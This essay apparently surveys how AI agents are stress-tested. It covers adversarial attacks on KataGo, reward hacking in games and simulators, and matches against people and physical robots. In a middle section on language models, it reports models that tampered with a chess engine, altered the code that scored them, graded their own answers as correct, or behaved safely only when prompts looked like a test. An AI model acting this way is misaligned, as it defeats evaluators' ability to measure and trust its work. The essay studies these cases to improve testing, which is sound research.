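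A patch can also create a weakness. In a position called seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. The patch often prevented KataGo from passing there, and another adversary learned to beat it by setting up such positions. That adversary lost to the original KataGo, which could pass. A tester who had attacked only the patched version might have mistaken this side effect of the patch for a fault in KataGo's play. Wang and colleagues ruled out the patch as the cause of the cyclic attack's success by repeating the attack on the unpatched program.

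### Go programs with defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original cyclic adversary later won none of its 50 games against an updated version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined this defence and two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program and compared the computing used for each adversary with that used for its victim. The adversaries again used 600 visits.

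| Defended program | Type of attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
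| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| New network design | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The KataGo versions in the table had trained on cyclic positions for 12 and 17 months. The "gift" attack against the earlier version was new. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Most sets of Go rules forbid such repetition, so this attack isn't an artefact like the passing attack. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network receives the forbidden moves as input. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the newer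 cyclic attack to the training. Tseng and colleagues still managed to train another cyclic adversary that beat the May version.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a victim to resist the latest adversary and training an adversary to beat the improved victim. Given enough search, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained against. The last adversary still won 42% of its games against the last victim at 65,536 visits.

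They also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate victims. It won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096, so the defence had some effect. But the defence also weakened KataGo's play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended version.

#### A different network

KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which lacks that local structure. The program won two of three games against professionals, but a cyclic adversary still beat it in 78% of games.

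This adversary had used more than four times as much computing as its victim, mostly in its earlier training against KataGo, so the 78% doesn't show that an attack from scratch would take little computing. The original cyclic adversary is a better test of the developer's suggestion. It had never trained against a transformer and was weak enough to lose to amateurs, but it still won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits. Convolution can't be the whole explanation if a program without it has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that only faces opponents that play as it does may never learn to evaluate these rings. They didn't test this by training a program in another way. They also cite a concurrent study in which a network combining both designs resisted cyclic positions better, but not completely.

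The defences all made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues ask whether a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moment, could have avoided the loss. Against these attacks an amateur almost always could, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring, so none of the defences would pass this test. The results also show that a developer learns little by testing a defence only against the attack that prompted it. KataGo's training had stopped the original adversary completely, but a retrained one still won nearly half its games.

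### A stronger attacker in a cyber-defence simulator

Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues (2026) report a result from computer security that looks similar but has a different explanation. In *The MAL Simulator*, they trained agents to defend a simulated computer network. A defender loses points when an attacker reads or alters data. It can shut down a machine or restrict its connections, but it loses points for that too, because people need those machines. The defenders' scores dropped significantly against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning.

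The learning defenders had trained against three simple attackers. One chose its steps at random, one explored broadly before going deep, and one went deep first. None of them distinguished valuable steps from useless ones. The new attacker had learned to reach its targets in few steps, and it tended to take a route through software flaws that was quicker and set off fewer alarms. The drop could therefore reflect opponent overfitting, since the defenders had never trained against such an attacker.

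However, the score of a hand-written defender dropped too. It followed one fixed rule, to protect any machine as soon as an alert appeared on it, and had no training in which to overfit. One of the learning defenders still had the best average score against the new attacker. The new attacker was also better in general. In separate tests on unfamiliar networks, it averaged −301 points, while the best of the simple attackers averaged −717. Much of the drop may therefore have occurred only because a better attacker does more damage.

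Nyberg and colleagues also didn't train this attacker against the frozen defenders, so the result doesn't show how badly a dedicated adversary could beat them. It shows that a defender's score against simple attackers poorly predicts its score against a capable one. Training some defenders against the new attacker and comparing them with the existing ones would show how much of the drop came from overfitting.

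### Whether a frozen agent is a fair target

One could object that this design favors the adversary. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games and could query KataGo's network at will, while KataGo did not learn from its losses. No human opponent gets these conditions. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. On this view, the experiments show only that a flawed player loses to an opponent with enough time to study it.

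KataGo's history gives the objection some support. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before their work. A program can evidently have an excellent record against people for years despite a flaw that would make it lose almost every game if opponents exploited it.

The usual defence of testing against a fixed agent is that people often deploy agents that way. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, because further learning could introduce new faults. An attacker who can obtain a copy, as anyone can with open-source software, can then practise against it in private. In these experiments, several adversaries needed less than a tenth of the computing used to train the victim.

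I think a better reply is that once one person has done the search, everyone else can use the result with almost no effort. The million training games were needed only to find the cyclic attack. The expert learned it from game records, and others then used it against programs whose networks they had never queried.

The objection therefore holds for a single match but is much weaker for a system that stays in use. If someone had trained an adversary against a frozen copy of Falco, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, the adversary's win rate would not have predicted how Banger would do in five fights, but it would have been a better guide to how Falco might fare after an enemy had studied it for a year.

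Tseng and colleagues suggest trying defences that update the victim agent while an adversary is still searching for an exploit. But Shen and How (2022), in *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, warn that an agent that adapts to one opponent may overfit to it and become easier for another to exploit. The rock-paper-scissors agent that always played paper had this problem.

Shen and How's method has the agent practise against a model of its current opponent, but keeps that model close to a varied set of opponents from earlier training. They tested it on two simulated robots. Two players jointly controlled each robot's body, one pushing forward and the other back. While the agent adapted to one opponent, a second opponent trained to exploit the changes. They report that the agent adapted and stayed hard to exploit, which suggests that the risk of exploitation is manageable, at least in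 small simulated tasks.

### The simulator stays the same

An adversary trains in the same simulator as its victim, so it can expose flaws in the victim's policy but not errors in the simulator's physics. The runner in You Shall Not Pass received the exact position of every joint in its opponent's body, and masking showed that the attack depended on this input. A real robot would have to estimate those positions from cameras or other sensors. Errors in the estimates might spoil the attack or make the robot fall more often, and Gleave and colleagues ran no trials on physical robots to find out which. Go avoids most of this problem because the main difference between the program's game and the human one was scoring.

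In the cyber-defence simulator, the results depended heavily on an unrealistic setting, the accuracy of the alerts. Against the three simple attackers, the hand-written defender lost about 6,100 points a game when every alert was accurate. It lost about 61,700 when each possible alert had a 1% chance of being false or missing at each step. A defender that did nothing lost about 81,000 in both cases. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that the real network they simulated produces false alerts at a rate of 1.7% to 3.3%, but they have not yet tested the agents on it. Training a stronger attacker in the simulator could not have revealed that the simulated alerts were too accurate.

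## Records of agents that scored by exploiting the environment

Agents in training sometimes find a simulator's errors before its developers do. For decades, researchers have published cases in which agents exploited the scoring rule, a programming bug, the simulated physics or the opponent's software. Several cases involve evolutionary algorithms instead of reinforcement learning. These algorithms test many variants of a program, keep those that score best and vary them again. They can produce the same exploits because they also select only for the score.

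### Points for the wrong thing

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximize those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

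OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agent raced better than people. A more accurate simulator wouldn't have helped, because the game was working as designed. Counting how often the boat finished the race would have exposed the problem.

In the Atari game Road Runner, a bird earns points by eating seed and knocking out the coyote that chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which the agent gets itself killed at a precise moment so that it can repeat part of Level 1. It earns more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

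Both agents collected points without progressing through the game, but more training would affect them differently. The boat earned more by circling than it could have by finishing the course normally, so a better learner would only get better at circling. The Road Runner agent was stuck in what Saunders and colleagues call a local optimum, and it could have earned more by learning Level 2.

The team also tried to block the exploit. For 4.5 hours, a person watched the game and stopped the agent from making moves that would get it killed on Level 1. The team then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions. Deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The network didn't classify those moves as dangerous, presumably because that position looked unlike its training examples.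 The team corrected mistakes in those examples and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20 but not to zero.

### A bug in an old arcade game

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train agents on eight Atari games. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, had each copy play one game and combined the best 50 into the next network. The algorithm found two exploits in Q\*bert, a game about hopping between platforms.

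In one case, the agent stopped trying to finish the level and jumped off the platforms whenever an enemy was beside it. The enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain another. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of such cases that Chrabaszcz and Hutter helped to write, instead reports that a known bug stopped the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The agent was exploiting the scoring rule according to the first account and a bug according to the second.

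The other exploit was clearly a bug. The agent completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about this bug.

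The exploit was also unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network in 30 games with slightly different starts, and 22 ended with low scores. Two of their three training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. The best run averaged 263,242, which is about what eight games near a million would produce by themselves, so an average score can depend almost entirely on an exploit that usually fails.

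An exploit can raise a win rate only so far, because each game counts as at most one win. An exploit that works in 8 of 30 games can add at most 27 percentage points. But an increase of that size is easier to mistake for skill than a score 40 times the old record.

### Hide-and-seek and the surfing seekers

Agents can also score well by exploiting errors in a simulator's physics. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project in which Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost immediately, the algorithm produced solutions with nearly perfect scores. They braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Because the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot, a landing that would have been disastrous in reality received a perfect score.

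That task had no opponent. In the hide-and-seek study *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the exploit arose because opponents were adapting to each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues used self-play to train teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96. After that, the hiders earned 1 point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward.

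The arena contained walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents received no reward for using objects but learned to use them.

| Games played | New tactic |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
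| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the progression to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Instead, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and "surf" to the shelter. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that grabbed the box beneath it carried the box along. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because they have only the crate to push against. The physics engine needn't have miscalculated anything, since the designers had allowed agents to move without pushing against anything.

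Competition helped produce this exploit. Surfing would have gained the seekers little while they could still carry a ramp to the shelter, but any other way in became valuable once the hiders had locked the ramps far away.

The hiders responded by learning to spend preparation time locking boxes, a defence against a tactic that would be impossible in a real game. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered this defence. As with the imaginary "glitch" in rock-paper-scissors, competition taught the agents to play around the simulator's error but didn't make the game more realistic. If the defence worked perfectly, a tester who watched only the final agents might see the hiders lock every box without ever seeing the surfing they were preventing.

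The agents had also learned tactics that make physical sense, such as building shelters and climbing ramps. Baker and colleagues tested how well these skills carried over by retraining the agents on five other tasks in the same simulator. The agents did slightly better than untrained ones on most tasks. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained agents and reached the same final reward, despite having built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily. Success at hide-and-seek was therefore weak evidence of general building skill, even in the same simulator.

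Surfing was one exploit. In another, some hiders left the arena, shielding themselves with boxes as they went. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote in its summary of the project that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

### Making the opponent crash

In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. Most used standard search methods, but one entry was an evolved neural network. Its output format let it choose squares extremely far away, and it evolved to open with such a move, which won many games. Lehman and colleagues explain that the opposing programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

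The network's move was legal and exploited a weakness in its opponents' software, not a flaw in the simulated game. This makes it an extreme case of opponent overfitting. Against a person, or a program that stored only the occupied squares, the opening would have wasted a turn. The network's wins are almost no evidence of how well it could get five in a row.

### Language models that tamper with the test

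Some recent AI agents are large language models, programs that generate text and can also operate a computer. They can exploit a test in more ways than an agent limited to a game's controls. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, asked language models to win at chess against a much stronger chess program. Some of the models altered the state of the game or interfered with the opposing program instead of outplaying it.

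A table of results could count these games as wins, but they are no more evidence of chess skill than the forfeits were of skill at noughts and crosses. The noughts-and-crosses network developed its trick through many rounds of selection in that game, while the language models had not been trained on this chess test. A tester therefore can't rule out exploits just because an agent has never practised in the test environment.

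The research organisation METR reported in 2025 that recent models working on software and AI research tasks had modified the code that scored them or copied existing reference answers. How testers count such runs can change the result a good deal. If ten attempts at one task include four honest successes, three cheating runs and three failures, the success rate is 70% when cheating runs count as successes and 40% when they count as failures.

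| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Discard | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 (70%) |

The highest rate is 1.75 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what the model accomplished, but it can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding those runs avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it can overstate the model's ability if the model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail.

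All three rates also depend on the testers recognising the cheating. Even the lowest rate would count any cheating runs they missed as successes.

### Whether exploits carry over to new tasks

An exploit that works in only one simulator matters less than a general habit of looking for exploits would. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty and the scoring program checked only the format of the answers. The model exploited the test if it invented a summary for the empty file without mentioning that the file was empty. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

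The team compared four pairs of models, each with an earlier version and one given further reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The later version exploited the loopholes more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged across the models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common in new settings, but it doesn't show that the models learned exploits during training and then reused them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues think this may have happened, particularly in coding, but they also suggest that honest training could have had the same effect. Some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability. The models in one pair also differed in more than their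 reinforcement learning.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a more direct test, which a team led by Pin-Yu Chen presented at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. The team trained language models in four settings with planted loopholes. In one, models graded their own answers and learned to call them all correct when audits were rare. Models that learned one exploit generally discovered others faster and used them better. Models trained on the outputs of a cheating model also cheated more. These results suggest that exploits can carry over, but IBM's summary gives no figures for the size of the effect.

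In another of the team's settings, models learned to behave safely when prompts looked like a test and unsafely otherwise. Lehman and colleagues describe a much older example with evolving computer programs. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs from copying themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that had sped up. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. When Ofria made those inputs look like the ones outside the test, the programs began to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so some passed by chance. A test that differs noticeably from normal conditions can select for agents that behave well only during the test.

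### What collections of cases leave out

These cases show that exploits happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which no exploit occurred. Attention also affects which cases people remember. Interconnects recounts how its writer's agent found a bizarre way to control a simulated cheetah. A Twitter thread about it went viral, and the case is now in DeepMind's list of similar examples.

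The collections may also miss many exploits. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually treat exploits as obstacles, fix the bug and publish nothing about it. The experiments on language models do report how often models cheat when given the opportunity, but the researchers built the loopholes, so these rates don't show how often loopholes occur in ordinary simulators.

The published cases are also unusually easy to notice. The boat was on fire, the Q\*bert score was about 40 times the old record, and Feldt became suspicious because his algorithm had solved a hard problem too quickly. If a flight simulator slightly understated drag in tight turns, and this raised an agent's win rate from 50% to 53%, nothing would look strange on video. A tester would need more than 1,000 games just to reduce the margin of error to 3 percentage points, and a more accurate simulator for comparison.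 The artefact that Javorsek suspected in the AlphaDogfight Trials could have been this small, in which case five fights would almost certainly not have revealed it.

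## Tests against adapting people and on physical machines

Matches against people and trials on physical machines can expose weaknesses that don't show up in simulator scores. An agent that depends on a slight error in simulated drag should do worse in a real aircraft, and one that depends on its training opponents' habits should do worse against a person who notices and changes tactics.

When an agent does worse in such a test, either the opponent's adaptation or the real physics may be responsible. A video game follows the same rules whoever is playing, so physics can't explain losses there. Robot sports combine real physics with human opponents, so the best clue to the cause is when the losses occur. An error in the simulated physics worsens the robot's play from the first rally, while a person needs time to learn, so losses caused by adaptation should increase during a match or from one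 match to the next. This clue is imperfect because a player may need several games to discover a shot that the simulator models inaccurately.

| Test | Physics and rules | Information and controls | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, public games, 2019 | As in training | As in training | Thousands of teams, free to try again |
| AlphaStar, online ladder, 2019 | As in training | More limited than in its January 2019 matches | People who didn't know they were facing it |
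| Ace, table tennis, 2025–26 | Real | Cameras and a robot arm | Skilled players, nearly all facing it for the first time |
| Swift, drone racing, 2022 | Real | Onboard sensors | Three champions on the same track |
| X-62A, dogfights, 2023 | Real | Real aircraft, but no real-world sensors for finding an enemy | A crewed F-16 |

### OpenAI's Dota 2 systems

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI began with a program for one-on-one games, which first played in public in 2017, against the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin. OpenAI later wrote that it had known this program "would be exploitable through clever strategies" but didn't know how exploitable OpenAI Five, its system for the five-on-five game, was.

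OpenAI Five learned through self-play in the actual game software, playing 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The researchers allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the characters that players control, and left out items that let one player control several units. Matches against people used the same restricted rules as training, so they mainly tested whether the agent had overfitted to its training opponents.

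The agent's results against strong human teams improved greatly over nine months.

| Date | Opponent | Games won by OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and former professionals | 2 of 3 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 of 3 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Pain Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0 of 2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 of 3 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 of 4 |
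| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 of 3 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 of 2 |

The losses in August 2018 have several possible causes. OpenAI (2018) reported that in the third game on 5 August, the audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes and deliberately gave it a bad team. That game tested the agent with a weak team rather than against a new strategy.

Team Secret's two wins look more like adaptation. OpenAI Five won the first game in 17 minutes, then lost games of 49 and 39 minutes. Berner and colleagues write that early versions of the agent focused on large group fights and fell behind if the other team avoided them. These versions could not recover, so they lost long games. Team Secret may have worked this out during the first game, although three games are too few to establish it.

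The last two losses came just after a rule change. On 18 August, OpenAI reduced each team's couriers, the units that carry items to the heroes, from several to one. It also removed what it called "cheating" observations, presumably information that a human player couldn't see. The agent lost both of its games the following week. But it had already lost twice to Team Secret under the old rules, so these losses are weak evidence that it had depended on the extra couriers or information.

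OpenAI kept training the agent, doubled the size of the main part of its network and recorded 12 straight wins against professional teams. Self-play can apparently reduce a weakness that people have found, even without training against people, although the larger network may also have helped. The final wins were against OG, which the researcher Irpan (2019) noted was only about 11th at the time in a ranking based on tournament results. He still didn't think the result was a fluke, because OpenAI Five had beaten other professional teams.

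The agent's skill also survived changes to the game. Dota 2's publisher occasionally alters the map, items and heroes' abilities, and it released one update shortly before the match against OG. Berner and colleagues found that after such updates the old policy generally played well enough to keep learning smoothly. An agent that relied on a narrow flaw in one version of the game would probably have had more trouble. OpenAI Five could also play on a team with people, although its teammates in training had always been copies of itself. OpenAI was surprised at how well this worked. The laser-tag agents that Lanctot and colleagues paired with partners from separate training runs had done much worse.

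#### Four days of public games

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five online in an event called Arena. It had switched off the agent's learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so people could look for weaknesses in an opponent that did not change.

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes right after the two sides chose their heroes. Excluding the abandoned games, the win rate was 99.0%. GamesBeat reports that the public played 459 games before anyone won. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, was the first to win, in a 45-minute game.

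One team won 10 of the 42 games that OpenAI Five lost, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days*. Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams. The other 28 therefore won the remaining 32 games, so at least 24 won only once.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* adds that the ten wins came in a row and that the team used split-pushing throughout, a strategy in which players attack in several places at once instead of gathering for one large fight. Luck is a poor explanation, since even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. OG, the world champions, had lost both of their games, so the ten wins probably owed more to the strategy than to better all-round play.

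Berner and colleagues write that the final agent relied heavily on large group battles. The copies it trained against presumably played much the same way, so it may have had little practice against a team that avoided such battles. OpenAI Five's losses in 2018 had also involved opponents who avoided fights, so later training may have reduced this weakness without removing it.

The average also gives little weight to opponents who had time to learn. The public teams played about 2.3 games each, hardly enough to study the agent. The same frozen policy can win 99.4% of its games against them and still lose ten in a row to one persistent team. The win rate is more relevant to a developer who expects many casual opponents, and the losing streak is more relevant to one who expects an enemy to find a weakness and keep using it.

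Arena did not test for an interface advantage. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds that Berner and colleagues give as typical for people. It also received all the visible information at once. Berner and colleagues don't believe that this made a significant difference. These advantages were not enough to prevent the ten losses to split-pushing.

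### AlphaStar under tighter limits

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, lost its live match in January 2019 after DeepMind made it use the game's camera. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the winner, a professional named Komincz, had already lost five games in a row to an earlier version, so he had experience of how such agents play. He may have won because of the camera, the change of agent or what he had learned.

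The January wins also led to a dispute about speed. StarCraft players control many units, so a player who can give more orders each minute has an advantage even without better strategy. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* notes that AlphaStar had played only as Protoss, one of the game's three races, and under more favourable conditions than DeepMind later imposed.

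DeepMind then built a version with tighter limits. In its paper on that version, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind concedes that removing human limits on speed "changes the nature of the game". The new agent had to move a camera to gather information, and it was subject to delays from the network and its own computing. Its peak rate of actions was substantially below that of human players. The lower rate removes the most obvious objection, though it doesn't make each action as imprecise as a person's.

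This version played on Battle.net, the game's official server, using the same maps and conditions as people. According to DeepMind (2019), it ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three races. Its strength therefore didn't depend on seeing the whole map or giving orders faster than any person could. This is good evidence against the claim that AlphaStar's earlier wins came only from its interface, although the new agent also differed from the January agents in ways other than these limits.

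The final version of AlphaStar was rated on a small sample of games. An intermediate version had already played 180 games. The Register (2019) reports that the final version started from that version's rating and played only 90 more games, or 30 with each of the three races if divided equally. The European server had about 90,000 players, so even at a rank above 99.8% of them, up to 180 could still be better. Rock Paper Shotgun concluded that AlphaStar couldn't beat the very best.

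Irpan had expected the restricted agent to beat everyone in these games. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, he judged that forecast "rather decidedly wrong". The January version had looked unbeatable to many people, which evidently led to too much confidence in how its successor would perform under human limits.

The ladder provided almost no evidence about adaptation. Vice reports that Blizzard, the game's publisher, told players they might meet AlphaStar and let them opt out, but kept it anonymous during games. Someone who lost to it couldn't knowingly study it or arrange a rematch, and someone who found a reliable way to beat it could have done so without realizing. Anonymity made the ladder a fairer test of average strength, because people didn't change how they played to suit a machine, but it also removed the conditions that had let one Dota 2 team win ten times in a row.

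### Robots that play table tennis

A table-tennis robot faces both real physics and human opponents. DeepMind tested one against people in 2024. According to *Robot Server*, an article on the project, the robot won 72% of points against beginners, 50% against intermediate players and 34% against players at the two most advanced levels.

These figures would look more extreme as win rates. If every point were independent and the first side to reach 11 won, the robot would win about 98% of games against beginners, 50% against intermediate players and 6% against advanced ones. A fairly modest difference in play can therefore produce a win rate close to 100% or zero, so a robot could lose many more games after a small decline in its play, whatever the cause.

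The robot's opponents also had to follow special rules. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) gives modified rackets, special rules for serving and receiving, a smaller playing area and a ban on certain shots as examples of earlier simplifications. Such rules can hide a robot's weaknesses by preventing opponents from exploiting them. An even easier test is a cooperative rally, in which nobody tries to win the point. *HITTER* (2025) reports rallies of up to 106 shots between a humanoid robot and people, which is good evidence of control but not of competitive strength.

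#### Ace in 2025

Dürr and colleagues built a stronger robot, Ace, at Sony AI. In April 2025 it played full matches under standard rules, except that the first player to reach 11 points won each game. It beat three of five elite players, who trained for an average of 20 hours a week, and won 7 of 13 games against them. It lost to both professionals it faced, winning 1 of 7 games. Three wins in five matches against elite players is consistent with a true win rate between about 15% and 95%.

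Ace had learned its rally shots entirely in simulation. Each training episode began with a ball flying towards the robot and ended when the robot hit it, missed it or was about to collide with something. The reward depended on whether the robot returned the ball and on details such as where the ball landed and how it spun. Dürr and colleagues couldn't use winning as the reward, because that would have required a simulated person who reacts realistically. Ace therefore had no training opponent to overfit to, though it could still overfit to the incoming shots it trained on.

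Several features of the simulator helped the policy work on a real table. During training, the policy received noisy, delayed measurements of the ball instead of exact positions. Dürr and colleagues also randomly varied the ball's simulated bounce and used data from real games to train a small neural network that corrected the simulated contact between ball and racket.

Ace's shots transferred well from the simulator to physical play, which is a strong counterexample to any claim that behaviour learned in simulation generally fails outside it. Ace returned more than 75% of balls spinning at up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns a second. In one rally the ball clipped the net, and Ace changed its swing 49 milliseconds later, in time to return it. Such bounces are rare and hard to simulate, so this return is evidence that the policy reacts to the ball instead of repeating movements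 that worked in training. Ace won points mostly by returning the ball consistently, not by hitting winning shots faster than its usual ones.

Ace still had an interface advantage, but a physically real one. It used nine fixed cameras to locate the ball within about 3 millimetres and three tracking cameras to measure its spin from the movement of the logo printed on it. A person has to judge spin by eye from one side of the table. Ace would keep this advantage in a tougher match, but it makes Ace's wins weaker evidence of how well it chooses tactics.

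Ace learned little strategy. Its training stopped after each shot, so it couldn't learn to set up a winning shot three strokes later. During matches, a separate program sampled the kind of shot to play. For serves, another algorithm searched for promising motions in simulation. Expert players then tried these serves on the real robot, and Sony kept the ones the players found challenging. The matches show that Ace's physical skill transferred from simulation to the real robot, but they are weak evidence about whether a strategy learned in simulation would.

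Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) says the company had to discard many competitive serves that worked in simulation but failed on the real robot. The simulator had used the same toss for every serve, whereas real tosses vary. When Sony searched for serves using many different tosses, far fewer failed. Opponents can't have caused those failures, since Sony tested the serves before the matches.

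#### Ace against professionals

Sony improved Ace after the April 2025 matches. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that the robot beat a professional for the first time that December, winning one of two matches against professionals. Between February and April 2026 it played eight more professionals. All were facing Ace for the first time, except that Shiomi returned for a second session. Sony gives the share of matches Ace won in each session.

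| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | Ace's win rate | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao (woman) | 195 | 100% | no |
| 26 February | Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 75% | no |
| 4 March | Ono (man) | 296 | 0% | no |
| 18 March | Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 100% | no |
| 18 March | Okano (man) | 179 | 100% | no |
| 25 March | Kihara (woman) | 13 | 100% | yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 33% | yes |
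| 25 March | Igarashi (man) | 211 | 50% | yes |
| 21 April | Hirano (woman) | 5 | 100% | yes |

Men and women have separate rankings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Sony describes Ace as "consistently outperforming professional players", which fits the results against women better than those against men. In the sessions with external umpires, Ace won every match against the two women but no more than half of its matches against either man.

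This difference probably has a physical cause. Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, said that men with better serves or more power could break through the robot's defence. In the April 2025 matches, Ace's return rate had dropped noticeably for balls faster than 16 metres per second, and so had its human opponents' rate. Ace's trouble with powerful players therefore doesn't necessarily mean they found a flaw in its policy.

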